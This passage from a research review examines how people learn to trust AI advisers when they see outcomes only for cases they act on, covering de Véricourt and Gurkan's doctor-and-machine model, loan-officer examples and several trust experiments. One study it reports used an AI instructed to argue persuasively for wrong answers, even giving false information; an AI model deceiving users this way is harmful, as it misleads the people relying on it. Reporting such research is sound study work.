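This can happen even if people don't give up on an option completely. Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the average of a person's results will tend to be too low whenever a better start leads them to collect more results. In one of his examples, payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Each learner sees two payoffs, then ten more if the first two averaged above zero and one more otherwise. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are below zero. They are biased downward because the first two payoffs make up two thirds of a learner's record after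 a bad start but only a sixth after a good one. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove a similar result in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* and apply it to clinical trials that test promising treatments on more patients.

Allowing for the size of the sample removes only part of the problem. Denrell also considers Bayesian learners, who combine their initial expectations with the evidence according to the rules of probability. Their beliefs are correct on average across all learners and options. But when payoffs and initial expectations follow bell curves, most of these learners still end up with a belief below that average, and a minority with higher beliefs balance them out.

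The bias in Denrell's averages eventually disappears if people keep sampling. Denrell and March note that slower learning or a less reliable memory also reduces the bias against risky and new options, but keeps people longer with options that really are bad.

The hot stove effect applies most directly when following an AI is the only way to learn about it. Often people can also learn about an AI while ignoring its advice, and this can even be a better way to learn than following it. A loan officer who ignores the advice may still see it, and the officer then learns from every loan they make whether the AI was right about that applicant.

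### A machine that may be better or worse than the doctor

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) model a person who supervises a machine over many cases, such as a doctor deciding whether to order biopsies. For each patient, the doctor and the machine each form a yes-or-no judgement, which the paper calls a signal, about whether the patient has cancer.

The machine is one of two types. Whenever the doctor and the machine disagree, the doctor would follow the machine if they knew it was the better type, and their own judgement if they knew it was the worse type. The doctor doesn't know which type it is, but does know how accurate each type would be, how accurate their own judgement is, and the base rate of cancer.

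The doctor believes with probability *b* that the machine is the better type. The doctor combines both signals, using *b* to decide how much weight to give the machine's, and orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least a threshold, *r*. A low *r* makes sense when missing a cancer is much worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. Because the stakes are high, the doctor always makes the best choice for the current patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

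The doctor updates *b* only after a biopsy, which reveals whether the machine was right. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias, a term from diagnostic research that they apply to how a person learns.

Suppose, for example, that the better machine flags 90% of patients with cancer and clears 90% of those without. Both figures are 60% for the worse machine and 75% for the doctor. As in the model, the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's among patients with the same true condition.

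After a biopsy, the doctor asks how likely each type of machine was to make that call, given the patient's true condition. The better machine makes a correct call 90% of the time and the worse one 60%, so a correct call multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 1.5. A mistake multiplies them by 10%/40%, or 0.25. It is easier to add than to multiply, so the model uses the logarithm of the odds, *L* = ln(*b*/(1 − *b*)):

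- After a biopsy that shows the machine was right, *L* rises by ln(1.5), or 0.405.
- After a biopsy that shows it was wrong, *L* falls by ln(4), or 1.386.
- Without a biopsy, *L* does not change.

One mistake therefore cancels about 3.4 correct calls. The doctor's trust tends to grow only if the machine is right about more than 77% of the patients who have biopsies. This threshold is the same at every base rate, which causes the problem described below.

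### What a doctor and a loan officer learn from 1,000 cases

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who always acted on their own judgement would eventually learn which machine they had, whatever the base rate. The doctor would biopsy the patients they had flagged. Among those patients, the better machine would be right 90% of the time, which is above the bar, and the worse one 60%, which is below it.

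But a doctor who comes to trust the machine will start to follow it, and this changes which patients have biopsies. The doctor now sees all of the machine's false alarms, but never finds out which patients it correctly cleared.

Consider a clinic where 20% of patients have cancer and the doctor orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer is at least 20%. The machine is the better type. At a bank, 80% of applicants would repay, and an officer lends to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. The bank's machine is the worse type. With these figures, the doctor and the officer follow the machine when *b* is above 50% and their own judgement when it is below. (In general, the model has two switching points. Between them, the person acts either only when both signals are positive or when at least one is.)

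| Machine | Person follows | Cases acted on, per 1,000 | Machine right | Machine wrong | Share right | Average change in *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, better machine | The machine | 260 | 180 | 80 | 69% | −38 |
| Clinic, better machine | Own judgement | 350 | 315 | 35 | 90% | +79 |
| Bank, worse machine | The machine | 560 | 480 | 80 | 86% | +84 |
| Bank, worse machine | Own judgement | 650 | 390 | 260 | 60% | −202 |

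At the clinic, following the machine makes the doctor trust it less. Cancer is uncommon, so even a good machine produces many false alarms, and only 69% of the biopsies find cancer. The doctor goes back to their own judgement and orders biopsies for some patients the machine would have cleared. The results show that the machine was usually right about these patients, so the doctor starts to trust it again. This cycle never ends, and the doctor never permanently accepts or rejects the machine.

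The cycle can be short. A doctor who is 90% sure that the machine is better loses that confidence after about 60 to 95 patients on average. In the long run, the doctor follows the machine about two thirds of the time, which leads to about 10 more missed cancers and 39 more unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 patients than always following it.

At the bank, the officer's belief about the machine tends to confirm itself. If the officer follows the worse machine, 86% of the applicants it recommends repay, and trust grows. If the officer relies on their own judgement, the machine's mistakes become obvious and trust falls. Early luck can decide which happens. An officer who starts out 60% sure that the machine is better drops to 27% if the first recommended borrower defaults, but rises to 69% if the borrower repays. Eventually, the officer becomes certain either that the machine is worse, which is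 true, or that it is better. An officer who starts out 80% sure that it is better has at least a 56% chance of ending up with the false belief.

### The two base rates where learning changes

Whether these failures occur depends on the base rate. Let *a* be the share of positive cases that a machine flags and *f* the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, with subscripts B for the better machine and W for the worse. For a person who follows the machine, trust neither rises nor falls on average when the base rate is

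*p* = *f* ln(*f*<sub>W</sub>/*f*<sub>B</sub>) / [*a* ln(*a*<sub>B</sub>/*a*<sub>W</sub>) + *f* ln(*f*<sub>W</sub>/*f*<sub>B</sub>)]

The better machine's rates for *a* and *f* give a base rate of 0.139/0.504, or about 0.28. The worse machine's rates give 0.555/0.798, or about 0.70. At its own base rate, each machine is right in 77% of its positive calls.

| Base rate | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
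|---|---|---|
| 28% or lower | The person never stops doubting it | The person learns the truth |
| Between 28% and 70% | The person learns the truth | The person learns the truth |
| Above 70% | The person learns the truth | The person may become certain that it is better |

A high base rate makes a machine look better than it is, and a low one makes it look worse, as with the hit rates that Einhorn and Hogarth described.

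Forcing the doctor to follow the machine would not help. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that when the base rate is below the lower threshold, a person who never overrules a better machine becomes certain that it is worse. Overruling the machine at least lets the doctor see some of the patients it correctly cleared, which keeps the doctor from becoming certain that it is worse.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* presents the endless doubt as a new explanation for why people and machines continue to share decisions. They could be sharing decisions just because the person has never found out which of them is better, even though the arrangement may look like a sensible division of labour.

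### Why the person can become certain of something false

The doctor and the officer weigh individual outcomes correctly, but they ignore what they could learn from the other cases. At the clinic, the better machine clears 740 of 1,000 patients, while the worse one would clear only 560. Because the doctor knows the base rate, the number of cleared patients is evidence about the machine even if nobody checks those patients.

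When a doctor follows the better machine, 1,000 patients lower *L* by about 38. Including what the two signals reveal about the 740 patients without biopsies would raise *L* by about 212, for a net gain of 174. At the bank, the worse machine turns down 440 applicants, while the better one would turn down 260. Including the rejected applicants would lower *L* by about 271, while the loans raise it by 84.

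De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that, in their model, someone who uses all this evidence eventually learns the truth. They also consider people who give the unchecked cases some weight, but less than they should. By their method, the doctor would need to give those cases only about 18% of their proper weight to end up permanently trusting the better machine. The officer would need to give them about 31% to avoid false certainty. In these examples, then, the failures occur only when people largely ignore the unchecked cases.

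Full updating rules out false certainty for a more general reason. Suppose the machine is worse, and a learner with a correct model uses all the evidence. Each case may raise or lower the odds that the machine is better, but on average the odds after the next case will equal the current odds. The chance that they ever reach 99 times their starting value is therefore at most 1 in 99. A learner who starts at even odds has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the wrong answer, and no chance of becoming permanently certain of it.

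This learner could still be unsure, for example if the machine's advice stopped appearing or if both types of machine would produce the same evidence. But the officer who follows the worse machine lacks this learner's protection against false certainty, because each applicant multiplies the officer's odds by 1.18 on average. Full updating would lower the odds enough after rejected applicants to bring that average back to 1.

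Ignoring unchecked cases can also mislead someone comparing different types of machine. De Véricourt and Gurkan extend the model to machines that complement the doctor's judgement. Suppose one type flags 95% of cancers but clears only 60% of healthy patients, while the other flags 60% of cancers and clears 95% of healthy patients. With the first type, the doctor at the clinic should order a biopsy only if both the doctor's own assessment and the machine's are positive. With the second, one positive assessment is enough.

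A doctor who is more than 64% sure that they have the first type will order a biopsy only when both signals are positive. Every biopsy makes them more confident. If it finds cancer, the odds that they have the first type rise by a factor of 95/60, or about 1.6, because the first type flags more cancers. If it doesn't, the odds rise by a factor of 40/5, or 8, because the first type also raises more false alarms. So the doctor could have the second type and never see a biopsy result that counts against their belief.

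### A person who is biased against the machine

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider people who, unlike the doctor and the officer in these examples, are prejudiced against machines. They model this bias in two ways.

One kind of biased person gives their own judgement extra weight when deciding. They need to be more confident in the machine before they follow it, but the base-rate thresholds and long-run results stay the same unless the bias is so strong that they would overrule even a machine they knew to be better.

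The other kind gives extra weight to the machine's mistakes when updating their belief, which does change what they learn. In the worked example, counting each mistake twice raises the bar from 77% to 87%. At the bank, 86% of the worse machine's recommended applicants repay, which no longer clears the bar, so the officer learns that the machine is the worse one. The better machine still passes, with 97% repaying, so moderate mistrust improves the officer's learning.

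Giving mistakes extra weight doesn't help the doctor, who already distrusts the better machine too much. Counting each mistake twice leaves the cycle of doubt in place. If the doctor counts each mistake more than about 2.6 times, periods of relying on their own judgement no longer restore their trust, and they become certain that the better machine is worse. Whether mistrust helps or harms learning depends on the base rate, which machine the person has, and how strong the mistrust is.

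### How realistic the model is

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove their results mathematically, but how closely people resemble the person in their model remains an open question. The model's most important assumption is that people learn nothing from cases whose outcomes they don't see.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Those who learned the correct answers came to trust a consistently helpful AI much more than a consistently unhelpful one. Those who didn't were persuaded by the unhelpful AI 48% of the time and by the helpful one 38% of the time.

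However, the participants without feedback had little else to learn from. In an earlier test of the questions, people answered only 47% correctly, so whether the AI agreed with them was almost no evidence of whether it was right. The doctor's own judgement is right 75% of the time, so the AI's agreement with it is useful evidence. Jones and colleagues also cite studies in which people adjusted to the quality of human advisers without being told the answers, for example when an adviser's guesses were much worse than their own.

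The model's prediction of endless doubt also depends on people leaving the missing outcomes blank. If the doctor followed the better machine and remembered every cleared patient as healthy, the machine would seem right about 920 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor would stop doubting it. At the bank, an officer who remembered every rejected applicant as a defaulter would also count 920 correct calls for the worse machine, which would make false trust more likely.

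The way the doctor uses the biopsies is also questionable. The doctor knows the base rate and the accuracy of each type of machine, so they could work out that 69% of the patients flagged by the better type should have cancer, compared with 27% for the worse type. Finding cancer in 180 of 260 biopsies would then be strong evidence that the machine is the better type, even if the doctor ignored everyone without a biopsy. The model's doctor instead considers how often each type is right about a patient whose condition is known, and forgets that the machine chose which patients to check.

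A confidence score could make this mistake less likely. If the better machine gave its flagged patients a 69% chance of having cancer, the doctor would expect 31% of the biopsies to find none, and the 80 false alarms would be no reason for distrust. A machine that only recommends a biopsy gives the doctor no expected rate of false alarms to compare the results with. Even with a score, the doctor's private knowledge could distort the record, as the loan officer's phone calls did.

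Some of the model's other simplifications make learning easier than it would be in practice. Few doctors know exactly how accurate a good or bad machine would be, and a machine's accuracy could usually take more than two values. Software updates can also change the machine before the doctor has learned much about the old version.

In the model, the doctor also never learns whether a patient without a biopsy had cancer. In practice, a missed cancer may cause symptoms later, while a correctly cleared patient has no reason to return. The better machine misses 20 cancers per 1,000 patients. If the doctor eventually learned of all 20 but nothing more about the healthy patients, *L* would fall by another 28, so this late feedback would increase the doctor's doubt.

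### Whether this could explain algorithm aversion

When people overrule good machines, researchers often attribute it to algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's forecasts to those of an algorithm that performs better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release about the model, argues that people can regularly overrule good machines without this bias. In it, De Véricourt suggests that perhaps "we are simply not learning how to effectively use machines correctly".

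In the model, an observer would see the clinic's doctor follow a good machine for a while, react to its false alarms and go back to their own less accurate judgement. This would look like algorithm aversion, although the doctor has no preference for human judgement and gives no extra weight to the machine's mistakes.

Selective feedback can't explain the best-known evidence for algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. In the first study, those people saw the true outcome for every practice forecast.

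People can also keep overruling advice when they see what would have happened if they had followed it. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had people play rock-paper-scissors with help from an algorithm. After each round, players could see their result and the one they would have had if they had made the opposite decision about the advice. Rejecting advice in one round consistently made them more likely to reject it in the next.

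People may also distrust only one kind of advice. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, an AI's recommendation to invest had no significant effect on experts' evaluations. The experts believed that a sound recommendation to invest required tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, and that an AI couldn't use such knowledge effectively. Selective feedback could help preserve this belief, because experts who turn down investments that the AI recommends may never learn how those investments would have done.

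Selective feedback is therefore only one possible cause of overruling. According to the model, doubt about a good machine should persist where positive cases are rare, and fade where they are common or where people start to see the outcomes of the cases they didn't act on. A general dislike of algorithms gives no reason to expect this pattern. If people overruled the machine just as often under all of these conditions, selective feedback would be an unlikely explanation.

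## What experiments with AI advice show

Most of the experiments described so far involved no AI. In experiments that do involve one, people usually learn how every case turned out or how none did. A loan officer learns only how the approved loans turned out, so these experiments can test the four views only indirectly.

### When people see every outcome

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked whether people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence scores. Their 200 participants each watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each one, they saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do well only by learning how the AI's scores related to its accuracy.

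The AI was right half the time in all four conditions, but its scores meant different things:

| AI's scores | Best rule for trusting the AI | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Score above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Score above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Score above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Score below 50% | 42% | 69% |

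People learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence within 50 trials. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that condition, 44% of participants failed to learn, meaning they were right in no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other conditions.

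The task was easier than judging a lender's AI. Even the standard scores were not calibrated. The formula that generated them implies that the AI was right about 96% of the time when its score was 60%, and about 4% when its score was 40%. Someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the trials correctly. A loan officer may have to notice a smaller gap, such as applicants with a 90% score repaying only 80% of the time, which takes many more cases.

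### How people adjusted their trust

Li and Steyvers fitted a learning rule to these judgements. If *c* is the AI's confidence score and *v* is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

ln(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to its score. Someone who takes scores at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. The average participant started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69, and so read a score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right.

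After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the result, *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both numbers then change in proportion to the error:

- *b* changes by a learning rate × (*g* − *v*).
- *w* changes by a learning rate × (*g* − *v*) × ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The learning rates can differ between *b* and *w*, and between right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, for example, the learning rate for *b* was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. Average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident AI.

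The rule may also explain why some people never understood the reversed scores. After a wrong answer, the learning rate for *w* was 0.50 among those who learned and 0.015 among those who didn't. The two groups changed their baseline trust at similar rates, but the non-learners hardly reconsidered what a high score meant. The fitted model matched 75% of all judgements, so it describes how people learned fairly well but leaves much unexplained.

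### The same rule with selective feedback

Participants found out whether the AI was right even when they had rejected its answer. Li and Steyvers did not report the calculations below, which are derived from the learning rule and assume that *b* and *w* change only when a person follows the AI.

Suppose all the applicants are correctly scored at 80%, and the loan officer also believes that 80% of them will repay. The officer lends as long as this estimate is at least 75%. To keep the arithmetic simple, only *b* changes, with a learning rate of 0.5.

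If the first borrower defaults, the estimate drops to 73% and the officer stops lending. If the first repays and the second defaults, it drops to just under 75%, and the officer also stops. Within five loans, 43% of such officers will have stopped. Eventually all of them will, because the learning rate never shrinks and a long enough run of defaults is bound to happen. A lower learning rate would only delay this. This is the hot stove effect, and here it affects even officers who started with the right belief. With full feedback, the same officers would see the other applicants repay and their estimates would recover.

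The result depends on the strict cut-off. Li and Steyvers instead modelled people as accepting the AI's answer with probability *v*. An officer who lent this way would still make 73% of the loans after the first default, so the estimate could recover.

Even then, people correct low estimates more slowly than high ones. Suppose an AI is right half the time. Someone who thinks it is right 90% of the time follows it in 90% of cases and sees the outcome in those cases, while someone who thinks it is right 10% of the time follows it and sees the outcome in only 10%. Both estimates are off by 40 percentage points, but the pessimist initially learns a ninth as fast as the optimist.

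This leaves a small permanent bias. If the AI's true accuracy is *a*, the average change in *b* per case is proportional to the average of *v*(*a* − *v*). In the long run that average must be zero, which gives

average *v* = *a* − (variance of *v*)/(average *v*)

If *a* is 80%, the average estimate is about 79% when the person's estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and about 75% when the standard deviation is 20 points. Selective feedback therefore does much less damage when people sometimes follow advice they doubt.

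The rule also affects beliefs about applicants whom the officer never approves, because *b* and *w* apply to every score. If all the learning rates are equal, a repaid loan at a score of 90% raises the officer's estimate for most other scores but lowers it for scores below 39%. With selective feedback, the officer could therefore become more and more certain that low scorers are bad risks just by watching high scorers repay. Full feedback would correct any mistake about low scorers, because the officer would see their outcomes too. The officer with selective feedback would be extending a pattern from the approved applicants to the rejected ones, rather than ignoring the rejected applicants or remembering them as defaults.

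Extending a pattern can sometimes help. Suppose a person with the average starting values and learning rates of 0.3 follows a reversed AI twice at a score of 80%, and it is wrong both times. Their estimate for a score of 20% rises from 41% to 52%, which may be enough for them to try following the AI at a low score. But someone who barely adjusts *w*, like the people who failed to learn in the experiment, would lose trust in the AI at every score and might never discover that it was more reliable at low scores.

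### When people see no outcomes

In four experiments by Jones and colleagues, an adviser argued for an assigned answer. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

The adviser built a track record over the first four discussions. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

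| Experiment | Adviser | Correct answers shown? | Adviser right all four times | Adviser right twice | Adviser wrong all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students in all) | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
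| 4 (263 people advised) | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants saw the correct answers, their odds of being persuaded were an estimated 15 times higher with an always-right AI than with an always-wrong one in the first experiment, and an estimated 12 times higher in the third. When participants didn't see the answers, the always-wrong AI was as persuasive as the always-right one. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance.

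The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. The third removed this doubt by randomly assigning people to see the answers or not. It was also a harder test for the AI. The last question in the first two experiments was one the participant felt unsure about, but in the third it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer.

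Participants who didn't see the answers still noticed some of the AI's mistakes, but their suspicions did not seem to make them distrust it. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, the AI persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But resisting a false answer didn't make them more cautious about the next one. In the second experiment, participants who didn't see the answers rated the always-wrong AI as mistaken more often than they did the always-right one, but were just as willing to accept its advice.

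Trust also tended to start high and fall. In the first experiment, the always-wrong AI's success rate dropped from 56% to 35% over the first four questions as participants saw its mistakes.

If loan officers also start out trusting the AI, selective feedback will correct only their trust in its advice to lend. Misplaced trust in its advice to refuse applicants could last indefinitely. This is an inference, because participants in these experiments didn't choose which answers they saw. The AI also gave no numerical confidence scores, and it had instructions to be as persuasive as possible, even when that meant giving false information.

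### Miscalibrated scores that people don't notice

An earlier study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), did show participants the AI's confidence scores. In two experiments with 126 participants each, people tried to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

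In the first experiment, participants got no help in judging the scores. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI classified it correctly. Choosing at random among "underconfident", "well calibrated" and "overconfident" would have given 33%. Most people thought the scores were about right.

Because of these mistakes, people with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong advice, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice. Using the AI improved accuracy by 12 percentage points when its confidence scores were well calibrated, but by only about 7 points when they were too high or too low.

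In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, showed them the correct answer after each practice question and reported the AI's overall performance. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. This doesn't show how much seeing outcomes helps, because the researchers had also told participants about the miscalibration. Recognising the problem didn't improve their decisions overall. They lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its confidence scores, though the predictions were as accurate as before, and they rejected more good advice.

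A loan officer who learns from defaults that an AI's scores are too high could make the same mistake. If applicants with a 90% score repay 80% of the time, the score may still be excellent at telling good applicants from bad ones, and the officer only needs to read 90% as 80%. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to make this kind of correction, perhaps because they had no judgement of their own to use instead.

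### Using agreement in place of outcomes

People can sometimes judge an adviser without learning the correct answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, found that people's trust reflected their advisers' accuracy and calibration about equally well with or without feedback. This seems to contradict the results of Jones and his colleagues, who suggest an explanation. People may trust advisers who confidently agree with them, which works if people are usually right. But Jones and his colleagues chose questions so that participants had been wrong on half of them, and the AI agreed with participants half the time whatever its track record, so they could not use agreement to judge its accuracy.

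Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested this idea with AI. Participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

In the first experiment, 301 people worked through 20 cases that most people felt sure about, then 10 difficult ones, without seeing any outcomes. The model was right in 70% of the first 20 cases for everyone, but the researchers varied which cases it got right, so that it agreed with participants about 45%, 67% or 90% of the time. People who had agreed with the model more often in the first 20 cases followed it more in the difficult ones, even when it was wrong. They also thought it was more accurate.

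In the second experiment, the researchers told 466 people how accurate the model had been overall in the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. People relied on the model more when the figure was 80%, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect.

A third experiment, with 402 people who again saw no outcomes, suggests that people look for obvious mistakes. The researchers varied how sure people felt about the cases where they agreed with the model and the cases where they disagreed. When people felt sure about the cases where they agreed, disagreeing on cases they also felt sure about made them rely on the model less. When the agreement came on difficult cases, such disagreement made no significant difference.

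Agreement is a reasonable guide to an AI's reliability if people are fairly good at the task and the AI makes different mistakes. Suppose the doctor from the earlier example, who is right 75% of the time, counts the machine as right whenever the two agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, a machine that is right 90% of the time will agree with the doctor in 70% of cases, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree in 55%. The better machine still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. A machine that makes exactly the same mistakes as the doctor, however, will agree every time. It will look perfect, although it is right only 75% of the time and adds nothing to the doctor's judgement.

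An officer with selective feedback can also use agreement with the AI to fill in missing outcomes. Under constructivist coding, the officer remembers the outcome they expected as if it had happened. If that expectation came from their own reading of the file, they will credit the AI for agreeing with them about rejected applicants and blame it for disagreeing. The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, however, learns nothing from patients who don't have a biopsy. Lu and Yin's results suggest that real people would draw conclusions from those patients, though not necessarily correct ones.

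However, in a similar experiment, people did not consistently rely on the AI more when it agreed with them more often. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. The AI gave a probability for each defendant, and participants were truthfully told that these probabilities were well calibrated. The researchers varied how often the AI agreed with participants on the hard cases.

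Agreement with the AI did make people more confident in their own predictions, but only if they had not seen the outcomes. Agreement may therefore strengthen an illusion of validity about one's own judgement rather than trust in the AI. The two studies' results might conflict because Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases that people felt sure about and showed only yes-or-no predictions, while Fogliato and his colleagues varied it on hard cases and showed probabilities.

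### What seeing the outcomes changes

Fogliato and his colleagues also randomly assigned people to see or not see outcomes during the first 15 cases. They then measured reliance over the next 15, when nobody saw outcomes. Seeing outcomes made people rely on the AI less. Among people the AI had seldom agreed with, final predictions matched the AI's 66% of the time for those who had seen outcomes and 76% of the time for those who had not. The AI was right about two thirds of the time in testing, so people shown outcomes saw it make many mistakes.

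By contrast, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) found that showing people outcomes raised their trust in an AI, and did so more reliably than explaining how the AI worked. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing the AI's. Those who learned the outcome after each case moved further towards the AI's estimates than those who did not.

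But feedback barely improved participants' accuracy. It led some people to adjust their estimates past the AI's and others to adjust away from it. When someone trusted the AI and its advice turned out worse than their own first guess, they trusted it much less in later cases and often went against it. People can overreact to single outcomes even when they see every outcome, which is a reason to take the high learning rates in the loan officer calculation seriously.

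In these experiments, outcomes could raise or lower trust, depending on how people's starting trust compared with what the outcomes showed. People with less feedback may therefore trust an AI too much or too little.

Few researchers have studied the question. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to people alone and AIs alone. Only 10 gave any participants feedback on outcomes, and none compared people who got feedback with people who didn't. Participants in a typical study did about 30 trials in one session.

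Berger and his colleagues compared the joint performance of people and AI with whichever did better alone. The combination tended to do worse by 0.17 standard deviations without feedback and better by 0.12 with it. The evidence that results differed with feedback was weak, and the plausible range for the difference ran from just below zero to 0.69.

The contrast was clearer in studies where the AI explained its predictions. In those studies, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. Explanations may help only if people can check whether the AI was right. But the comparison is between different studies with different tasks, so something other than feedback could have caused the difference.

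### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to both give people an AI's confidence scores and show them outcomes only for the cases they act on. Some come close. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants saw an AI's confidence with each prediction, but they learned either every answer or none. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* concerns late outcomes rather than missing ones.

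In that study (2026), people played games with advice from several AI agents, and the researchers looked at how the final score of one game changed the players' strategy in the next.

Some conclusions about selective feedback are still fairly safe. An officer who approves everyone with a score of 80% or more, and has no private information, sees every outcome at those scores, much as Li and Steyvers's participants did. With enough loans, the officer should be able to notice and correct a consistent error in that range. At lower scores, the officer sees no outcomes, and the experiments by Jones and his colleagues suggest that the officer won't learn whether the AI's predictions are right just by seeing more of them.

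It is less clear what the officer would come to believe about the low scores. The officer might extend the pattern from the high scores, remember the rejected applicants as having defaulted, treat the approved ones as typical, or count the AI's agreement with their own judgement as success. People don't need to do any of this when they have full feedback, and without any feedback they have no observed outcomes to extend or treat as typical.

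An officer who sees 40% of the outcomes will not necessarily end up 40% of the way between someone who sees none and someone who sees them all. In the full-feedback experiments, the outcomes were accurate evidence about the AI, but an officer's records may not be. When the officer phoned employers and turned down the worst risks, 90% of the approved applicants with a 90% score repaid, although only 70% of all applicants with that score would have. Someone who learned as well as Li and Steyvers's best participants would conclude from those records that the score was correct, and would become more certain with each new loan. Someone who saw no outcomes would not have this misleading evidence.

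## Whether the missing outcomes can be recovered

A bank that wants to know how its rejected applicants would have done can estimate the answer from its records, or it can lend to some of them and find out. The case for estimation is that past decisions varied. One officer approved people whom another would have refused, and those loans give some evidence about applicants near the border. The case against it is that every estimate rests on an assumption the records can't test, and that the records contain nothing to estimate from if no officer would approve a certain kind of applicant. If so, the bank has to deliberately lend to a few applicants it would normally reject.

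### A lenient judge and a strict judge

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a method called contraction, which uses the differences between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of two judges (the numbers are invented). The lenient judge releases 900, and 90 of them fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 700, and 63 fail to return. A researcher can compare an AI with the strict judge in four steps:

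1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since their outcomes are all known.
2. Rank them by the AI's risk score.
3. Detain the 200 riskiest on paper, which leaves 700 released, as many as the strict judge released.
4. Count how many of those 700 failed to return.

If 50 of the 200 riskiest failed to return, 40 of the remaining 700 did.

| | Detained | Released | Released and failed to return |
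|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient judge** | 100 | 900 | 90 |
| **Strict judge** | 300 | 700 | 63 |
| **Lenient judge, then the AI** | 300 | 700 | 40 |

The researcher doesn't have to guess what a detained defendant would have done, because the AI only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known. But the comparison depends on cases being randomly assigned to judges. If the lenient judge had been given milder cases, the AI would have looked better than the strict judge for that reason alone.

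Contraction also leaves the lenient judge's 100 detentions in place. The judge may have noticed something in court that the AI doesn't know about, and an AI working alone might have released some of those people. The figure of 40 therefore applies to an AI working after a lenient judge. The method cannot assess any policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. At a bank, it could not show whether applicants refused by even the most lenient officer would have repaid.

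Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions using several strategies, one of which relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. In one policy simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could also reduce racial disparities. These gains come from choosing better which defendants to release, and an algorithm can do that even if its scores are badly calibrated for the people whom nearly every judge detains.

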